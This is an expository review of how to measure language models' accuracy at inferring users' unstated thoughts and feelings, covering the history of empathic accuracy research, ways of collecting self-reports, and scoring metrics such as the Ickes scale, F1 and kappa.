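# Measuring how accurately language models infer people's unstated feelings and intentions

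## What empathic accuracy measures

Empathic accuracy is how closely one person's inferences about what another person is thinking or feeling match that person's own account. The idea comes from social psychology, where researchers have mostly applied it to pairs of people, such as romantic partners or counsellors and their clients. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar task. To give a good answer, they have to work out from a few typed words what someone wants and sometimes how that person feels.

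Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a packing list for five days in Lisbon with hand luggage only. The user doesn't mention that this is their first trip alone, or that they keep worrying about leaving their medication at home. Researchers call the user the *target*, the person whose thoughts, feelings or intentions are being inferred, and the chatbot the *perceiver*, the person or model making the inference. A researcher then asks the user what was going through their mind as they typed, and the user's answer, "nervous, convinced I'll forget my pills", is the *self-report*. A perceiver that guessed "anxious about the trip" would be close, while "looking forward to a holiday" would be a sensible guess about people who ask for packing lists but wrong about this user.

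Inferences are judged against the user's self-report because nobody else has access to what the user felt. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with personality, which researchers can also check against the opinions of people who know the target. For passing thoughts and feelings, the standard more or less has to come from the person who had them. Empathic accuracy covers the content of a thought as well as the mood. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) gives the example of a woman at a bar who is feeling good. She may be glad that a hard day at work is over, or pleased that the person next to her is flirting. A perceiver who cannot tell which has missed most of what is on her mind.

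### Where the idea came from

Therapists were the first to want a measure like this. Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed client-centred therapy, held that a therapist must perceive a client's inner frame of reference accurately. If he was right, ranking applicants for counselling jobs by this ability would be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* describes an influential attempt to measure it, which the psychologist Rosalind Dymond published in 1949. Two people who had just spent a short time together rated themselves and each other on six traits, such as self-confidence and friendliness. Each then predicted the other's self-ratings and the ratings the other had given them. The closer the predictions were to the actual ratings, the higher the empathy score.

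Critics, above all Lee Cronbach in 1955, pointed out that a rater could score well without paying any attention to the other person. A rater who believes that Harvard graduates are self-confident will be right about a graduate who describes himself that way, from the stereotype alone. Two people who both tick the middle of every scale will also score as highly empathic. Cronbach argued that a high score might reflect only the rater's picture of the "generalized other". *Normative accuracy* is accuracy that comes from knowing what most people would think or feel in the situation, and *distinctive accuracy* is accuracy about how this target differs from most people in the same situation.

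The criticism held the research back for decades, until the social psychologist William Ickes revived it by studying how well people infer momentary thoughts and feelings instead of traits. Ickes and William Tooke introduced the term "empathic accuracy" in 1988. In 1990, Ickes and three colleagues published an experiment in which they filmed pairs of people talking. Each person then watched the tape and reported what they had been thinking and feeling, and their partner tried to guess what it was. Ickes later defined empathic accuracy as the ability to correctly infer "the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings".

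The definition does not specify how the perceiver reaches an accurate inference. Imagining oneself in the other person's place counts, as does relying on a stereotype or making a lucky guess. A researcher can therefore score a language model's inferences without first settling whether a model can have empathy. Cronbach's problem also remains. Hodges and Kezer asked 326 White American students to infer the thoughts of men from the Middle East, and students who relied on stereotypes did better, not worse as the researchers had expected. The stereotypes may have helped because they were less negative than the researchers had expected.

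*A scoping review of empathic accuracy* counted 172 empirical studies up to September 2022 that used either Ickes's method or a related one, in which perceivers continuously track how good or bad the target feels. Human perceivers are only moderately accurate.

### The dispute over the name

According to an interview summary on the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy's *Culture of Empathy Builder* page, Ickes regards Rogers's phrase "accurate empathy" as an important precedent for the term "empathic accuracy", and says he became an empathy researcher more or less by accident, because his recording method led him there.

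Some of his successors would now like to drop the word "empathy", which covers several abilities and attitudes. Zaki et al. (2009) separate sharing another person's feelings, being concerned for their welfare, and judging correctly what they think and feel. Empathic accuracy is only the last of these, and it does not reliably accompany the other two. In *It Takes Two*, a study in *Psychological Science*, people who readily share others' emotions were more accurate than others only when the target was expressive.

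Schroeder, Husman and Hodges (2025), in *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, prefer the term "inferential accuracy" because "empathic accuracy" wrongly suggests that the skill always leads to kind behaviour. They give the example of a poker player who reads an opponent to win money. Hodges and colleagues use "thought-feeling accuracy" for the same reason, citing con artists and people who work out what their partner fears in order to make the fear worse. They also ask why nobody called the skill "exploitative accuracy", since one of the earliest experiments found that people were better at reading those they were attracted to, and attraction is a self-interested motive.

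Hodges and colleagues reviewed 79 papers that used some version of Ickes's method. Fourteen of these linked accuracy to an outcome that mattered to someone other than the perceiver, such as support or aggression, and in 13 of the 14, greater accuracy went with better treatment of others. That would support keeping the name "empathic accuracy", but the correlation may have more to do with whom psychologists chose to study than with the skill. Of the 79 papers, 24 studied romantic couples and another six studied caregivers or counsellors, people who presumably already wanted to help the target. Hodges and colleagues also concede that experiments on harmful uses are scarce. Most of the literature still uses the name, which does little harm as long as nobody reads sympathy or good intent into it.

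### What people confuse it with

The evidence behind headlines that AI is more empathic than people is rarely about empathic accuracy. It is often about how well a model writes. A chatbot could end every packing list by saying how stressful travel can be, and it would sound caring to anxious and cheerful users alike without inferring what either felt. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) traces the recent claims to experiments in which models wrote replies to short emotional passages. These passages already contain the emotion, so there is little left to detect. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, report the opposite gap in humans, a "silent empathy effect" in which people feel empathy but fail to express it.

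Hodges and colleagues point out that people usually don't notice when someone has misread them, unless the perceiver says the wrong inference aloud or acts on it. *Felt understanding*, meaning how well understood a person believes they are, can therefore be high while accuracy is low.

Judging whether someone else's reply is empathic is a separate task, and models are good at it. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts, crowdworkers (people paid to label text online) and three models rated the supporters' replies on 21 items, such as whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. The researchers measured agreement using weighted kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance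 and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' median agreement was 0.58 with each other and 0.60 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less, at 0.33 in the paper's results and 0.20 in its discussion. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in February 2026.

All of these ratings are about the text of a reply. Kumar and colleagues deliberately set aside the kind of empathy that means how well one person understands another. An expert's rating is also a *third-party label*, an observer's judgement of what somebody felt or meant, which researchers often use where a self-report would be better. In one of the four datasets, the people who had asked for support rated the replies themselves. On six of that dataset's nine items, the experts' ratings barely agreed with theirs, with a median kappa of 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the crowdworkers. Kumar and colleagues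 suspect that support-seekers and crowdworkers both inflate their ratings to be nice, which could exaggerate their agreement. They may well be right, but the model still agrees closely with experts whose ratings barely match those of the people the replies were for.

*Theory-of-mind puzzles*, which test the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others, look closer to empathic accuracy, but their answers follow from the story alone. In a typical puzzle, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, her brother moves them to a shelf, and the solver has to say where Anna will look. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, cite a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski in which newer models outperformed older ones on such puzzles. Because Anna is fictional, the story contains everything there is to know about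 her. What the packing-list user feels or intends is a fact outside the text, and the text may not be enough to settle it.

*Emotional intelligence tests* have probably produced the most impressive results. In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues gave five published tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, and ran each test ten times per model. The models averaged 81% correct, against a human average of 56%, and every model scored more than one standard deviation above the human mean. The human figures come from the test designers' original samples, mostly students and online workers, rather than from people tested alongside the models, but the gap is large on every test.

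| Test | What test-takers choose | Basis of the answer key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | The emotion a character most likely feels, or its likely cause | A theory of which situations produce which emotions | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | The pair of emotions a character feels | Cue patterns from theory and earlier data | 85% | 67% |
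| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for a character | Expert judgement | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | What they would think in an upsetting situation at work | A classification of coping strategies as adaptive or maladaptive | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | How to deal with another person's emotion at work | Conflict management theory | 75% | 45% |

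Such a score does not show that a model can tell what its users feel, mainly because of how the answer keys work. In one item, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses among joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. Relief is presumably the keyed answer, and for most people it would be correct. But a real person in Alfonso's position might dread the replacement, or might have spent a year winning that supervisor over. Alfonso is fictional, so nobody can check what he felt. Because the key records what a person would *most likely* feel, even full marks can be evidence only of normative accuracy, not of distinctive accuracy. Cronbach made the same objection to Dymond's scale.

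The test items also contain many clues. In a sample item from the Geneva blends test, Rachel is at a concert, her heart beats faster, she closes her eyes and she wishes the moment could last forever. Someone who asks a model for a packing list gives no such clues, nor a list of five emotions to choose from. Three of the five tests are about handling an emotion well, which is a different skill from detecting one. Schlegel and colleagues similarly caution that real conversations are often ambiguous or incomplete, and that their tests don't show how well a model can use what it has learned about an individual over a long exchange.

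Hodges and colleagues report that people's accuracy about others' changing thoughts and feelings was unrelated to their scores on common tests of reading nonverbal cues in the few studies that measured both. Those tests use material such as photographs of faces, so they are only loosely comparable to written vignettes, but the finding suggests that one standardised social test cannot simply be substituted for a measure of empathic accuracy.

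The 81% still has value. Schlegel and colleagues argue that sound knowledge of emotions is a prerequisite for dealing well with people, and a model that failed the Alfonso item would probably do poorly with real users. The stereotype experiment showed that general knowledge about people also helps perceivers with real targets. A model that does well on these tests probably starts with an advantage, but researchers need actual users and their self-reports to find out whether it can get any further.

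Can Ickes's method, which he built for people watching each other on videotape, serve as a benchmark of how well a language model understands its users? And what happens if models become good at understanding them? A chatbot that correctly infers the worry behind a packing list could put the medication at the top, but it could also use that worry to sell the user travel insurance they do not need.

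## Obtaining people's own reports of their thoughts and feelings

To find out whether a chatbot understood a user, a researcher has to ask what the user was thinking or feeling. The researcher can ask while the user is typing or months later, and can let them answer in their own words or choose from a list of emotions. These choices may affect both the user's answer and what a model's score means. Social psychologists have mostly collected reports from people watching videos of themselves. In two newer procedures for written text, authors label what they have written or chatbot users make private notes during the conversation.

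### Watching the recording back

In Ickes's procedure, a video helps the target remember a conversation. Hodges and Kezer used it in their stereotype experiment, filming nine men who had grown up in the Middle East as each answered an interviewer's questions for about ten minutes. Each man then watched his own interview and paused it whenever he remembered having had a thought or feeling. At each pause he typed the time and completed the sentence "I was thinking/feeling…". The researchers cut the interviews into clips that ended at those moments, and perceivers wrote down what they believed the man had been thinking or feeling at that point. In other studies, the tape stops at arbitrary intervals. This keeps targets from choosing only the thoughts they find easy to report, though some stops will probably land on moments when they had little in mind.

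The perceiver can be the other person in the conversation or an outsider. In what Hodges and colleagues call the dyadic version, both people report their own thoughts and infer their partner's. Every perceiver then has a different target, so a high score may only mean that the partner was easy to read. These perceivers can also assume that their partner feels as they do, which will often be right when partners feel alike. *Naturalistic social cognition*, an early study of same-sex pairs, found that partners in male pairs reported more similar feelings than partners in female pairs. Outsiders all watch the same recordings, so their scores can be compared with each other.

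A language model can infer what a user is thinking either as a participant in the conversation or as an outsider reading the transcript. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) had people talk to one of eight models and then gave the transcripts to eleven models to interpret. The comparison among the eleven is fair because they all read the same conversations. But it tests how well a model reads a user's reactions to another model's replies, while a chatbot in use has to read reactions to its own.

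Ickes's procedure records particular thoughts in the target's own words and ties each one to a moment, but it is slow. Hodges and Kezer gave each man $20 or an hour and a half of course credit and used three to six clips from him, so each usable thought cost roughly $3 to $7 before any inference or scoring. The procedure suits tests in which a model reads or watches a conversation up to some point and writes what the target was thinking. In a chatbot conversation, the user could scroll back through the chat log instead of watching a video.

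### Rating a feeling from moment to moment

For *It Takes Two*, Jamil Zaki, Niall Bolger and Kevin Ochsner had targets report numbers instead of words, adapting Robert Levenson and Anna Ruef's rating-dial method. The target talks on camera about an emotional event from their life, then watches the video and moves a dial or slider between "extremely negative" and "extremely positive" whenever the feeling changes. Perceivers watch the same video and move the slider to show how they think the target felt. *Not As Good as You Think?* used a nine-point scale, averaged the ratings over two-second periods and correlated the perceiver's averages with the target's.

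The instructions should specify which feelings to rate, because a person can be calm while describing a very distressing event. In *Empathic Accuracy in Female Adolescents with Conduct Disorder*, the researchers told targets to rate how they had felt while speaking, not how they had felt during the event.

Continuous rating gives about sixty data points from two minutes of video, and nobody has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The ratings show how a feeling rises and falls but not what it is about. Hodges and colleagues know of one study that measured perceivers with both this method and Ickes's, and the two sets of scores were uncorrelated. A model that does well on one could therefore do badly on the other. Continuous rating suits models that process speech or video. A typed chat has no continuous signal to rate, although users could rate their mood after each message.

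### Labelling one's own writing

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 social media users in the United States for screenshots of five to fifteen posts they had each written in the past year. For each post, participants ticked every emotion that applied on a list of 27, or "neutral". The task took 10 to 15 minutes and paid $2.50, or about 42 cents for each of the 729 valid posts. Strangers and language models then labelled the same posts.

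This procedure is cheap and, unlike the others, cannot have affected what people wrote, because they wrote their posts before they had heard of the study. One weakness is that some posts could have been almost a year old when people labeled them. A more important weakness is that the researchers asked which emotions people believed their post *expressed*, which may not be what they felt. Someone who felt lonely at a friend's wedding and wrote a cheerful post about it could truthfully tick "joy". The labels are therefore good for testing whether a model picks up what an author meant to convey, but less good for testing whether it detects a feeling that the author kept back.

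### Writing notes during a chat

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected reports from people while they were using a chatbot. Each of the 1,058 participants chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes for each. They could click a button under each message they sent to write why they had sent it, and a button under each answer to write their reaction. The chatbot could not see these notes. Someone who asked for a packing list might have written "scared of forgetting my pills" as the reason and "this is just a generic list" as the reaction.

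Of the four procedures, this one comes closest to what a test of chatbots needs, because the targets are chatbot users who chose their own tasks. It is also the only one that separates a user's *reason* for sending a message from their private *reaction* to the answer. The whole session took about 20 minutes.

Participants wrote only 10,174 notes for 17,058 messages, however, so at least four messages in ten have no note. A missing note does not mean that the user had no thought. The reaction box also asked users where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied, which encourages them to review the answer. A user whom the answer made more anxious might not think to mention that feeling.

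Asking for more than short notes quickly takes a lot of work from participants. Lubrano and colleagues let participants tag any turn of a conversation with an emotion and its intensity. They then went back through every turn, revised their tags, answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about what the model had done and what they would have preferred, and drafted the reply they would have liked. This produced a very detailed record of 200 conversations, but from only eleven people, too few to represent chatbot users in general.

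### Choosing when and how to ask

Asking people about their thoughts and feelings during an event interrupts it, and asking afterwards relies on memory. Watching a recording is meant to help them remember, but it may also lead them to judge themselves as an observer would. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared two sets of recordings of people speaking. In one, the speakers rated their feelings straight after each monologue. In the other, they rated them after re-watching themselves. The study compared these ratings with observers' ratings, using a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For how positive or negative the speakers felt, agreement was 0.30 when they rated themselves straight away and 0.78 when they had re-watched the recording. For how calm or excited they felt, agreement was -0.04 and 0.56, respectively.

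El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing is the likely reason. If they are right, people who watch themselves on tape partly judge their feelings from their own face and voice, and Ickes's procedure makes targets seem easier to read than they are. However, the re-watched conversations were acted, unlike the monologues. Actors try to make emotions visible, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from timing.

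Researchers can also collect the reports over days or weeks. *Empathic Accuracy in Clinical Populations* (Rum and Perry, 2020) describes diary studies, mostly of couples, in which both partners record their own state and their guess about the other's every day. A diary would suit tests of an assistant that remembers a user from one week to the next, but it isn't needed to test a single chat.

Fixed labels are quick to choose and easy to score, but targets can report only what is on the list. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, added "relief" to their list after several people in a pilot study found it missing. Lubrano and colleagues used the twenty words of a standard mood questionnaire, which include both "jittery" and "nervous" but not "sad". People also use the same words differently. Some report feeling anxious and angry whenever they report feeling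 sad, so a researcher learns less when they choose "anxious" than when someone who distinguishes these feelings does.

Free text avoids the fixed list, but someone must later decide whether "anxious about the trip" matches "convinced I'll forget my pills". It also demands more of the target, because people often lack words for complex or overlapping feelings, as Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations*. Their app let 33 participants choose each time between a quick scale, a written reflection and a conversation with a language model. The conversation might help people express themselves, but it would be risky for a benchmark, because a model would be helping to write the reports used to score other models. The safest order is probably free text first and a short rating scale second, so that the scale does not suggest an answer.

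Researchers should ask about feelings and intentions in separate questions. Someone who asks for a packing list certainly wants something but may not feel any particular emotion, and will name one anyway if the form requires it. The form should let people answer "nothing in particular".

### Are self-reports the truth?

*Change in Objective Measure of Empathic Accuracy Following Social Cognitive Training* uses the word "true" for the thoughts and feelings that targets reported, though many psychologists would object to that word.

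The best-known objection to self-reports comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the causes of their own behaviour and instead give explanations that sound plausible.

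This is a serious problem for reports of *why* someone did something, but less so for reports of what they felt. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know more about their own emotions and plans than observers do. A user who says "I asked for a list because I was worried about my pills" could be right about being worried but wrong that the worry led to the request. The reasons in ThoughtTrace are therefore more open to the objection than simple reports of feelings would be. Asking users what they wanted from a message, instead of why they sent it, would reduce the risk.

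Self-reports can be the standard only for what people are aware of. Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge (2012) describe feelings as ranging from vague to distinct, and discuss cases in which a person's behaviour shows signs of an emotion although the person does not seem to feel it. A model that infers irritation from a user's curt messages could therefore be right about the emotion but be marked wrong because the user did not feel irritated.

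Knowing how a conversation turned out can lead people to report earlier thoughts and feelings that fit the outcome better than the ones they actually had. The packing-list user who gets an excellent list may remember being less worried than they were. Ickes's targets already know how the conversation ended when they report on its beginning. ThoughtTrace's notes can have the same problem, because participants could add them at any point, even after their ten minutes were up, and could have fitted a reason to whatever happened next. Each note has a timestamp, though, so a researcher can leave out the late ones.

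People also withhold thoughts and feelings. A target who found the interviewer dull may well not type that into the interviewer's computer, and a perceiver who correctly guesses "bored" will then get no credit. Jin and colleagues hid the notes from the chatbot and promised participants anonymity, but also said they would evaluate the quality of the notes. This may have encouraged people to write something that sounded sensible, whether or not they had thought it.

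Having to report a thought can change it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that participants who know they must explain themselves may form clearer intentions or more extreme preferences, because these are easier to put into words. They describe their data as "thoughts-as-reported" rather than "thoughts-as-occurred". Researchers could measure part of this effect by asking randomly chosen participants to chat without making notes, then checking whether their messages differ from those of the participants who make notes.

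The usual reply to these objections is that nobody has better access to a person's thoughts and feelings than that person. Even heart rate and skin conductance may show only that somebody is agitated, not that they are thinking about their pills. This is a good reason to score inferences against self-reports, but the reports can still be wrong, and a perceiver who doesn't fully match them may sometimes be closer to the truth than the person who gave them. A benchmark should therefore estimate how accurate its reports are, which can be done in several ways.

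Researchers can check the reliability of these reports by asking some targets about the same moments again a few days later. If their two answers often disagree, no perceiver can be expected to match the first one perfectly. The check is not strict, because targets may remember what they said. Targets can also rate how confident they are in each report. If perceivers do better on the confident reports, some of their apparent failures probably come from vague reports rather than poor inference.

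The most informative check on a person's report may be to look at what they do next. If a user reports worrying about medication and then asks whether pills can go in hand luggage, that is some evidence that the worry was real. In ThoughtTrace, adding users' notes to the conversation improved predictions of their behaviour by a relative 41.7%, so the notes contain information that the messages alone do not. Part of the improvement could come from the note-taking itself, since a user who has just written down that an answer was too generic may be more likely to complain about it.

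### Third-party labels as a substitute

Third-party labels are easier to collect than self-reports. Observers often agree with one another about what a person feels, but their labels can still differ from the person's own. Labat and colleagues had 179 people play customers in typed conversations with a human operator posing as a customer service bot. Each participant then labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and three annotators labelled the same messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators scored 0.61 with one another and 0.21 with the participants.

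In most cases of fear, relief or admiration, only the participant reported the emotion, but in 91% of cases of "desire", only the annotators did. Labat and colleagues suggest that annotators relied on explicit words such as "want" and "thank you". The participants were acting out invented problems, so their words may have reflected their feelings less closely than a real customer's would. But training or testing a model on such labels would still reward it for treating a polite phrase as a feeling.

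El-Tawil and colleagues trained a speech model on observers' labels and used it to estimate how calm or excited people sounded in the monologues. Its agreement was 0.48 with other observers but 0.03 with the speakers. Models agreed better with speakers on how positive or negative they felt, at about 0.3, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 when the topic was one that a language model had rated as highly significant to the speaker personally. Third-party labels are thus least misleading for how positive or negative someone feels when talking about something important to them. They are also the right standard for judging how a message comes across to other people.

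### Simulated users as a substitute

When a benchmark simulates the user, no person reports their own thoughts or feelings. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EYT-Bench, a benchmark of 3,400 conversations between 17 models and a user played by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simulated user receives a description of a person, a topic, an initial emotion and a goal. At each turn it writes a message and provides three labels: one of 12 explicit intents, such as "Seeking Advice", one of 8 latent intents, such as "Need for Security", and one of 15 emotions. The tested model has to predict these labels, and Gong and colleagues treat the simulated user's labels as the correct answers.

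With simulated users, a researcher can run thousands of conversations without asking anyone to reveal anything, and the users don't get embarrassed or tired. But the labels are not reports of anyone's feelings. If Gemini plays a nervous traveller and attaches "Need for Security" to a request for a packing list, the label reflects what Gemini produces for nervous travellers, which may not match what a particular traveller would say.

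The results are hard to interpret for the same reason. With one of the two sets of personas, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched 80% of the latent intents, while six other models matched between 8% and 15%, about what random guessing among eight labels would give. DeepSeek's model may be much better at understanding people, or it may just label messages more as Gemini does. The benchmark contains no real users, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also tested, and it matched fewer than half of the latent intents that it had produced when playing the user. This is evidence against a simple advantage for the model that produced the labels, but it also suggests that the labels do not follow clearly from the conversations.

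Gong and colleagues had five people rate 59 turns for qualities such as empathy, to see whether they agreed with the *LLM judge*, the language model that scored the replies. The raters did not check the intent and emotion labels. In addition, the published prompt that asks models to name the user's emotion offers ten options, which leave out sadness and all six of the positive emotions that the simulated user can have. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, a model that followed it could never have identified those emotions correctly.

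A study with real participants could contain the same mistake, but a participant would probably have complained that their emotion was missing, as people did in Labat and colleagues' pilot. Simulated users are more useful earlier, for finding faults in the software and scoring before a researcher pays people for their reports.

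## Scoring an inference against the report

Once researchers have the user's report and the model's inference, they must decide how closely the two match. For the packing-list user who was nervous about forgetting their pills, "anxious about the trip" deserves more credit than "looking forward to a holiday". The scoring rule determines how much more, and the choice of rule can change which of two models scores higher.

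### The Ickes scale

Researchers who collect reports in the target's own words usually score inferences on a three-point scale that Ickes and his colleagues recommended in 1990. Judges compare each inference with the report and give it 0 if the content is different, 1 if it is similar but not the same, and 2 if it is essentially the same. The perceiver's score is the points earned divided by the points possible.

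Suppose a model makes ten inferences, of which two score 2, five score 1 and three score 0. It earns 9 of 20 possible points (2 × 2 + 5 × 1), or 45%. Only two of the ten inferences were essentially right, so the percentage is not the share of inferences the model got right. A model with nine 1s and one 0 would also get 45%, even though none of its inferences was essentially right. Researchers should therefore publish how many inferences got each score as well as the percentage.

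The middle mark is the hardest to apply. "Anxious about the trip" gets the feeling but misses the pills, so most judges would probably give it 1. "Worried about forgetting their passport" is also close, but some judges might call it different content. Researchers therefore average the scores of several judges. For *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues (2016) filmed 155 couples discussing a conflict and had four trained judges score each inference. The judges' agreement was between 0.67 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. That is decent, but one judge could still give a 1 where another gave a 0.

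Hinnekens and colleagues stopped an 11-minute video every 90 seconds, or about seven times. With so few stops, one extra mark on a single inference raises a person's score by about seven percentage points, so individual scores are rough. A model can make thousands of inferences, which gives it a much steadier score. The researchers also scored thoughts and feelings separately. A benchmark could do the same, giving "anxious about the trip" full marks for the feeling and few or none for the thought.

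### Pairing inferences with the wrong reports

Even a model that knew nothing about a user would earn some points, because some inferences fit almost anyone. "Wants a quick, useful answer" resembles what many chatbot users would report. A researcher can find out how many points come from such inferences by shuffling the reports so that each inference is paired with the wrong report. The judges then score a mix of real and mismatched pairs without knowing which are which.

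If the ten inferences in the example earn 3 of 20 points against the wrong reports, the baseline is 15%, and only 30 percentage points of the model's 45% score reflect matching content. A single shuffle can give an unusually high or low baseline, so it is better to average several.

The baseline also depends on where the wrong reports come from:

- Reports by the same user at other moments show whether the model followed changes during the conversation, because anything that was true of the user throughout will match the wrong reports too.
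- Reports by other users who made a similar request show how much of the score is normative accuracy.
- Reports by users who asked for something unrelated are the easiest to beat and will usually make the model look best.

Another useful baseline is the user's own message. Hodges and Kezer found that perceivers were more accurate when their inferences were closer to what the target was saying aloud. Listening to people's words is a good way to understand them, but a model that turns "I need a packing list" into "thinking that they need a packing list" has inferred almost nothing. Having judges score the message as though it were an inference shows how much the model adds to it.

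### Correlation for continuous ratings

When the target and the perceiver both move a slider, researchers can score the inference without judges. The usual measure, introduced by Zaki et al. (2008), is the correlation between the two series of ratings. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step, 0 if they have no linear relationship and -1 if they move exactly opposite to each other.

Correlation ignores the level of the ratings. A perceiver who thinks a cheerful target is miserable can get a perfect score if the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A shared trend can also raise the score. If someone tells a story that gets steadily sadder, a perceiver who moves the slider steadily down will score well even with the sound off. Comparing the perceiver's ratings with a target's ratings of a different video would show how much of the score comes from such trends. Correlation also works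 badly for targets whose feelings hardly change, because it then depends on tiny movements of the slider, and it can't be calculated if the target never moves the slider.

### Separating tracking from directional bias

Tessa West and David Kenny's *The Truth and Bias Model of Judgment* (2011) offers a way to separate two things that a single score mixes together. One is tracking, meaning how closely the inferences follow the rises and falls in the reports. The other is *directional bias*, the perceiver's tendency to infer more or less of a state than the target reports. In its simplest form, the model is:

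inference − average report = directional bias + tracking × (report − average report) + error

A tracking value of 1 means the inference rises by one point for each one-point rise in the report, and 0 means it does not follow the report. Suppose a user rates their anxiety after each of four messages as 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, and three models try to infer these ratings.

| Model | Inferences | Correlation | Tracking | Directional bias | Average error |
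|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 1 | 1 | +20 | 20 |
| B | 35, 45, 55, 65 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 50, 50, 50, 50 | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Models A and C have the same average error, although A follows every change in the user's anxiety and C follows none. A and B both have perfect correlation with the user's reports, although A always overestimates the anxiety and B infers only half of each change. If A's bias is the same for other users, its developers can get accurate inferences by subtracting 20 from each one. Subtracting a constant from C's inferences would not make them follow changes in anxiety.

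West and Kenny's full model can also include other influences on a judgement, such as the perceiver's own mood. This would help account for the couples and friends who assume that the other person feels as they do.

Unreliable self-reports pull the tracking value below 1 even for a model that infers users' feelings perfectly. Four ratings are far too few for a real study, so researchers normally estimate tracking and bias from many targets at once.

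### F1 and kappa for emotion labels

When users choose emotions from a list, the obvious score is the percentage of labels that the model gets right, but this can be very misleading if one answer is common. Suppose users report anxiety for 20 of 100 messages. A model labels 30 messages as anxious, 15 of them correctly, and correctly leaves 65 unlabelled, so it scores 80%. A model that never labels a message as anxious would also score 80%.

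The *F1 score* avoids this by combining precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "anxious" labels that were right, here 15 of 30, or 0.5. Recall is the share of the anxious messages that the model labeled "anxious", here 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.6 here and 0 for the model that never uses the "anxious" label.

F1 has the opposite weakness, because a model can get a fairly good score by labeling every message "anxious". It would get 0.33 in this example, and 0.89 if 80 of the 100 messages were anxious. F1 scores from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the emotion is about equally common in both. When there are many emotions, researchers often calculate F1 for each one and average the results, so an emotion that three users reported counts as much as one that three hundred reported.

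*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often the users and the model each use a label. Here, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.3 for "anxious" plus 0.8 × 0.7 for "not anxious", or 0.62. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.80 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47. The model that never says "anxious" gets 0. Shuffling the users' labels would also produce 62% agreement on average, so kappa corrects for the same chance agreement that the mismatched pairs measure. But when nearly all users report the same thing, chance agreement is so high that a few mistakes can bring kappa close to 0.

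If the user chose "anxious", all of these scores count "nervous" as just as wrong as "delighted". *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) reports a measure of error as well as exact matches with self-reported emotions. A researcher can also give partial credit, for example half a point for a neighbouring emotion, but then has to decide which emotions are neighbours. Psychologists often arrange emotions by how pleasant and how arousing they are, which puts fear close to anger, yet a chatbot should answer a frightened user quite differently from an angry one. It is probably safer to ask a group of people which confusions they would consider minor. The researcher should fix the list before seeing any results and recalculate the baseline with it, because partial credit also raises the scores of models that guess.

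### Sentence similarity

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the Ickes scale. One approach uses *embedding models*, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine similarity between the lists for the inference and the report, which is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

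*Predicting Empathic Accuracy from User-Designer Interviews* (Nguyen, Beck and Hölttä-Otto, 2023) tested this method on 449 pairs of sentences. Following Ickes's procedure, product designers had guessed what potential users were thinking during interviews, and three judges scored the guesses from 0 to 2. The cosine similarities had a correlation of 0.66 with the judges' average scores, compared with 0.84 on a general benchmark of sentence similarity. Training the embedding model on about 6,000 general sentence pairs raised the benchmark correlation to 0.86 but lowered the interview correlation to 0.62.

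*Large Language Models for Predicting Empathic Accuracy*, by Fabunmi, Halgamuge and colleagues, compared six embedding models on more than 400 designer and user pairs. It concluded that choosing a model by its reported results on general language tasks could lead to errors in judging how well a designer understands users. Further training on these pairs improved the models, whereas in the earlier study further training raised the correlation only from 0.66 to 0.68.

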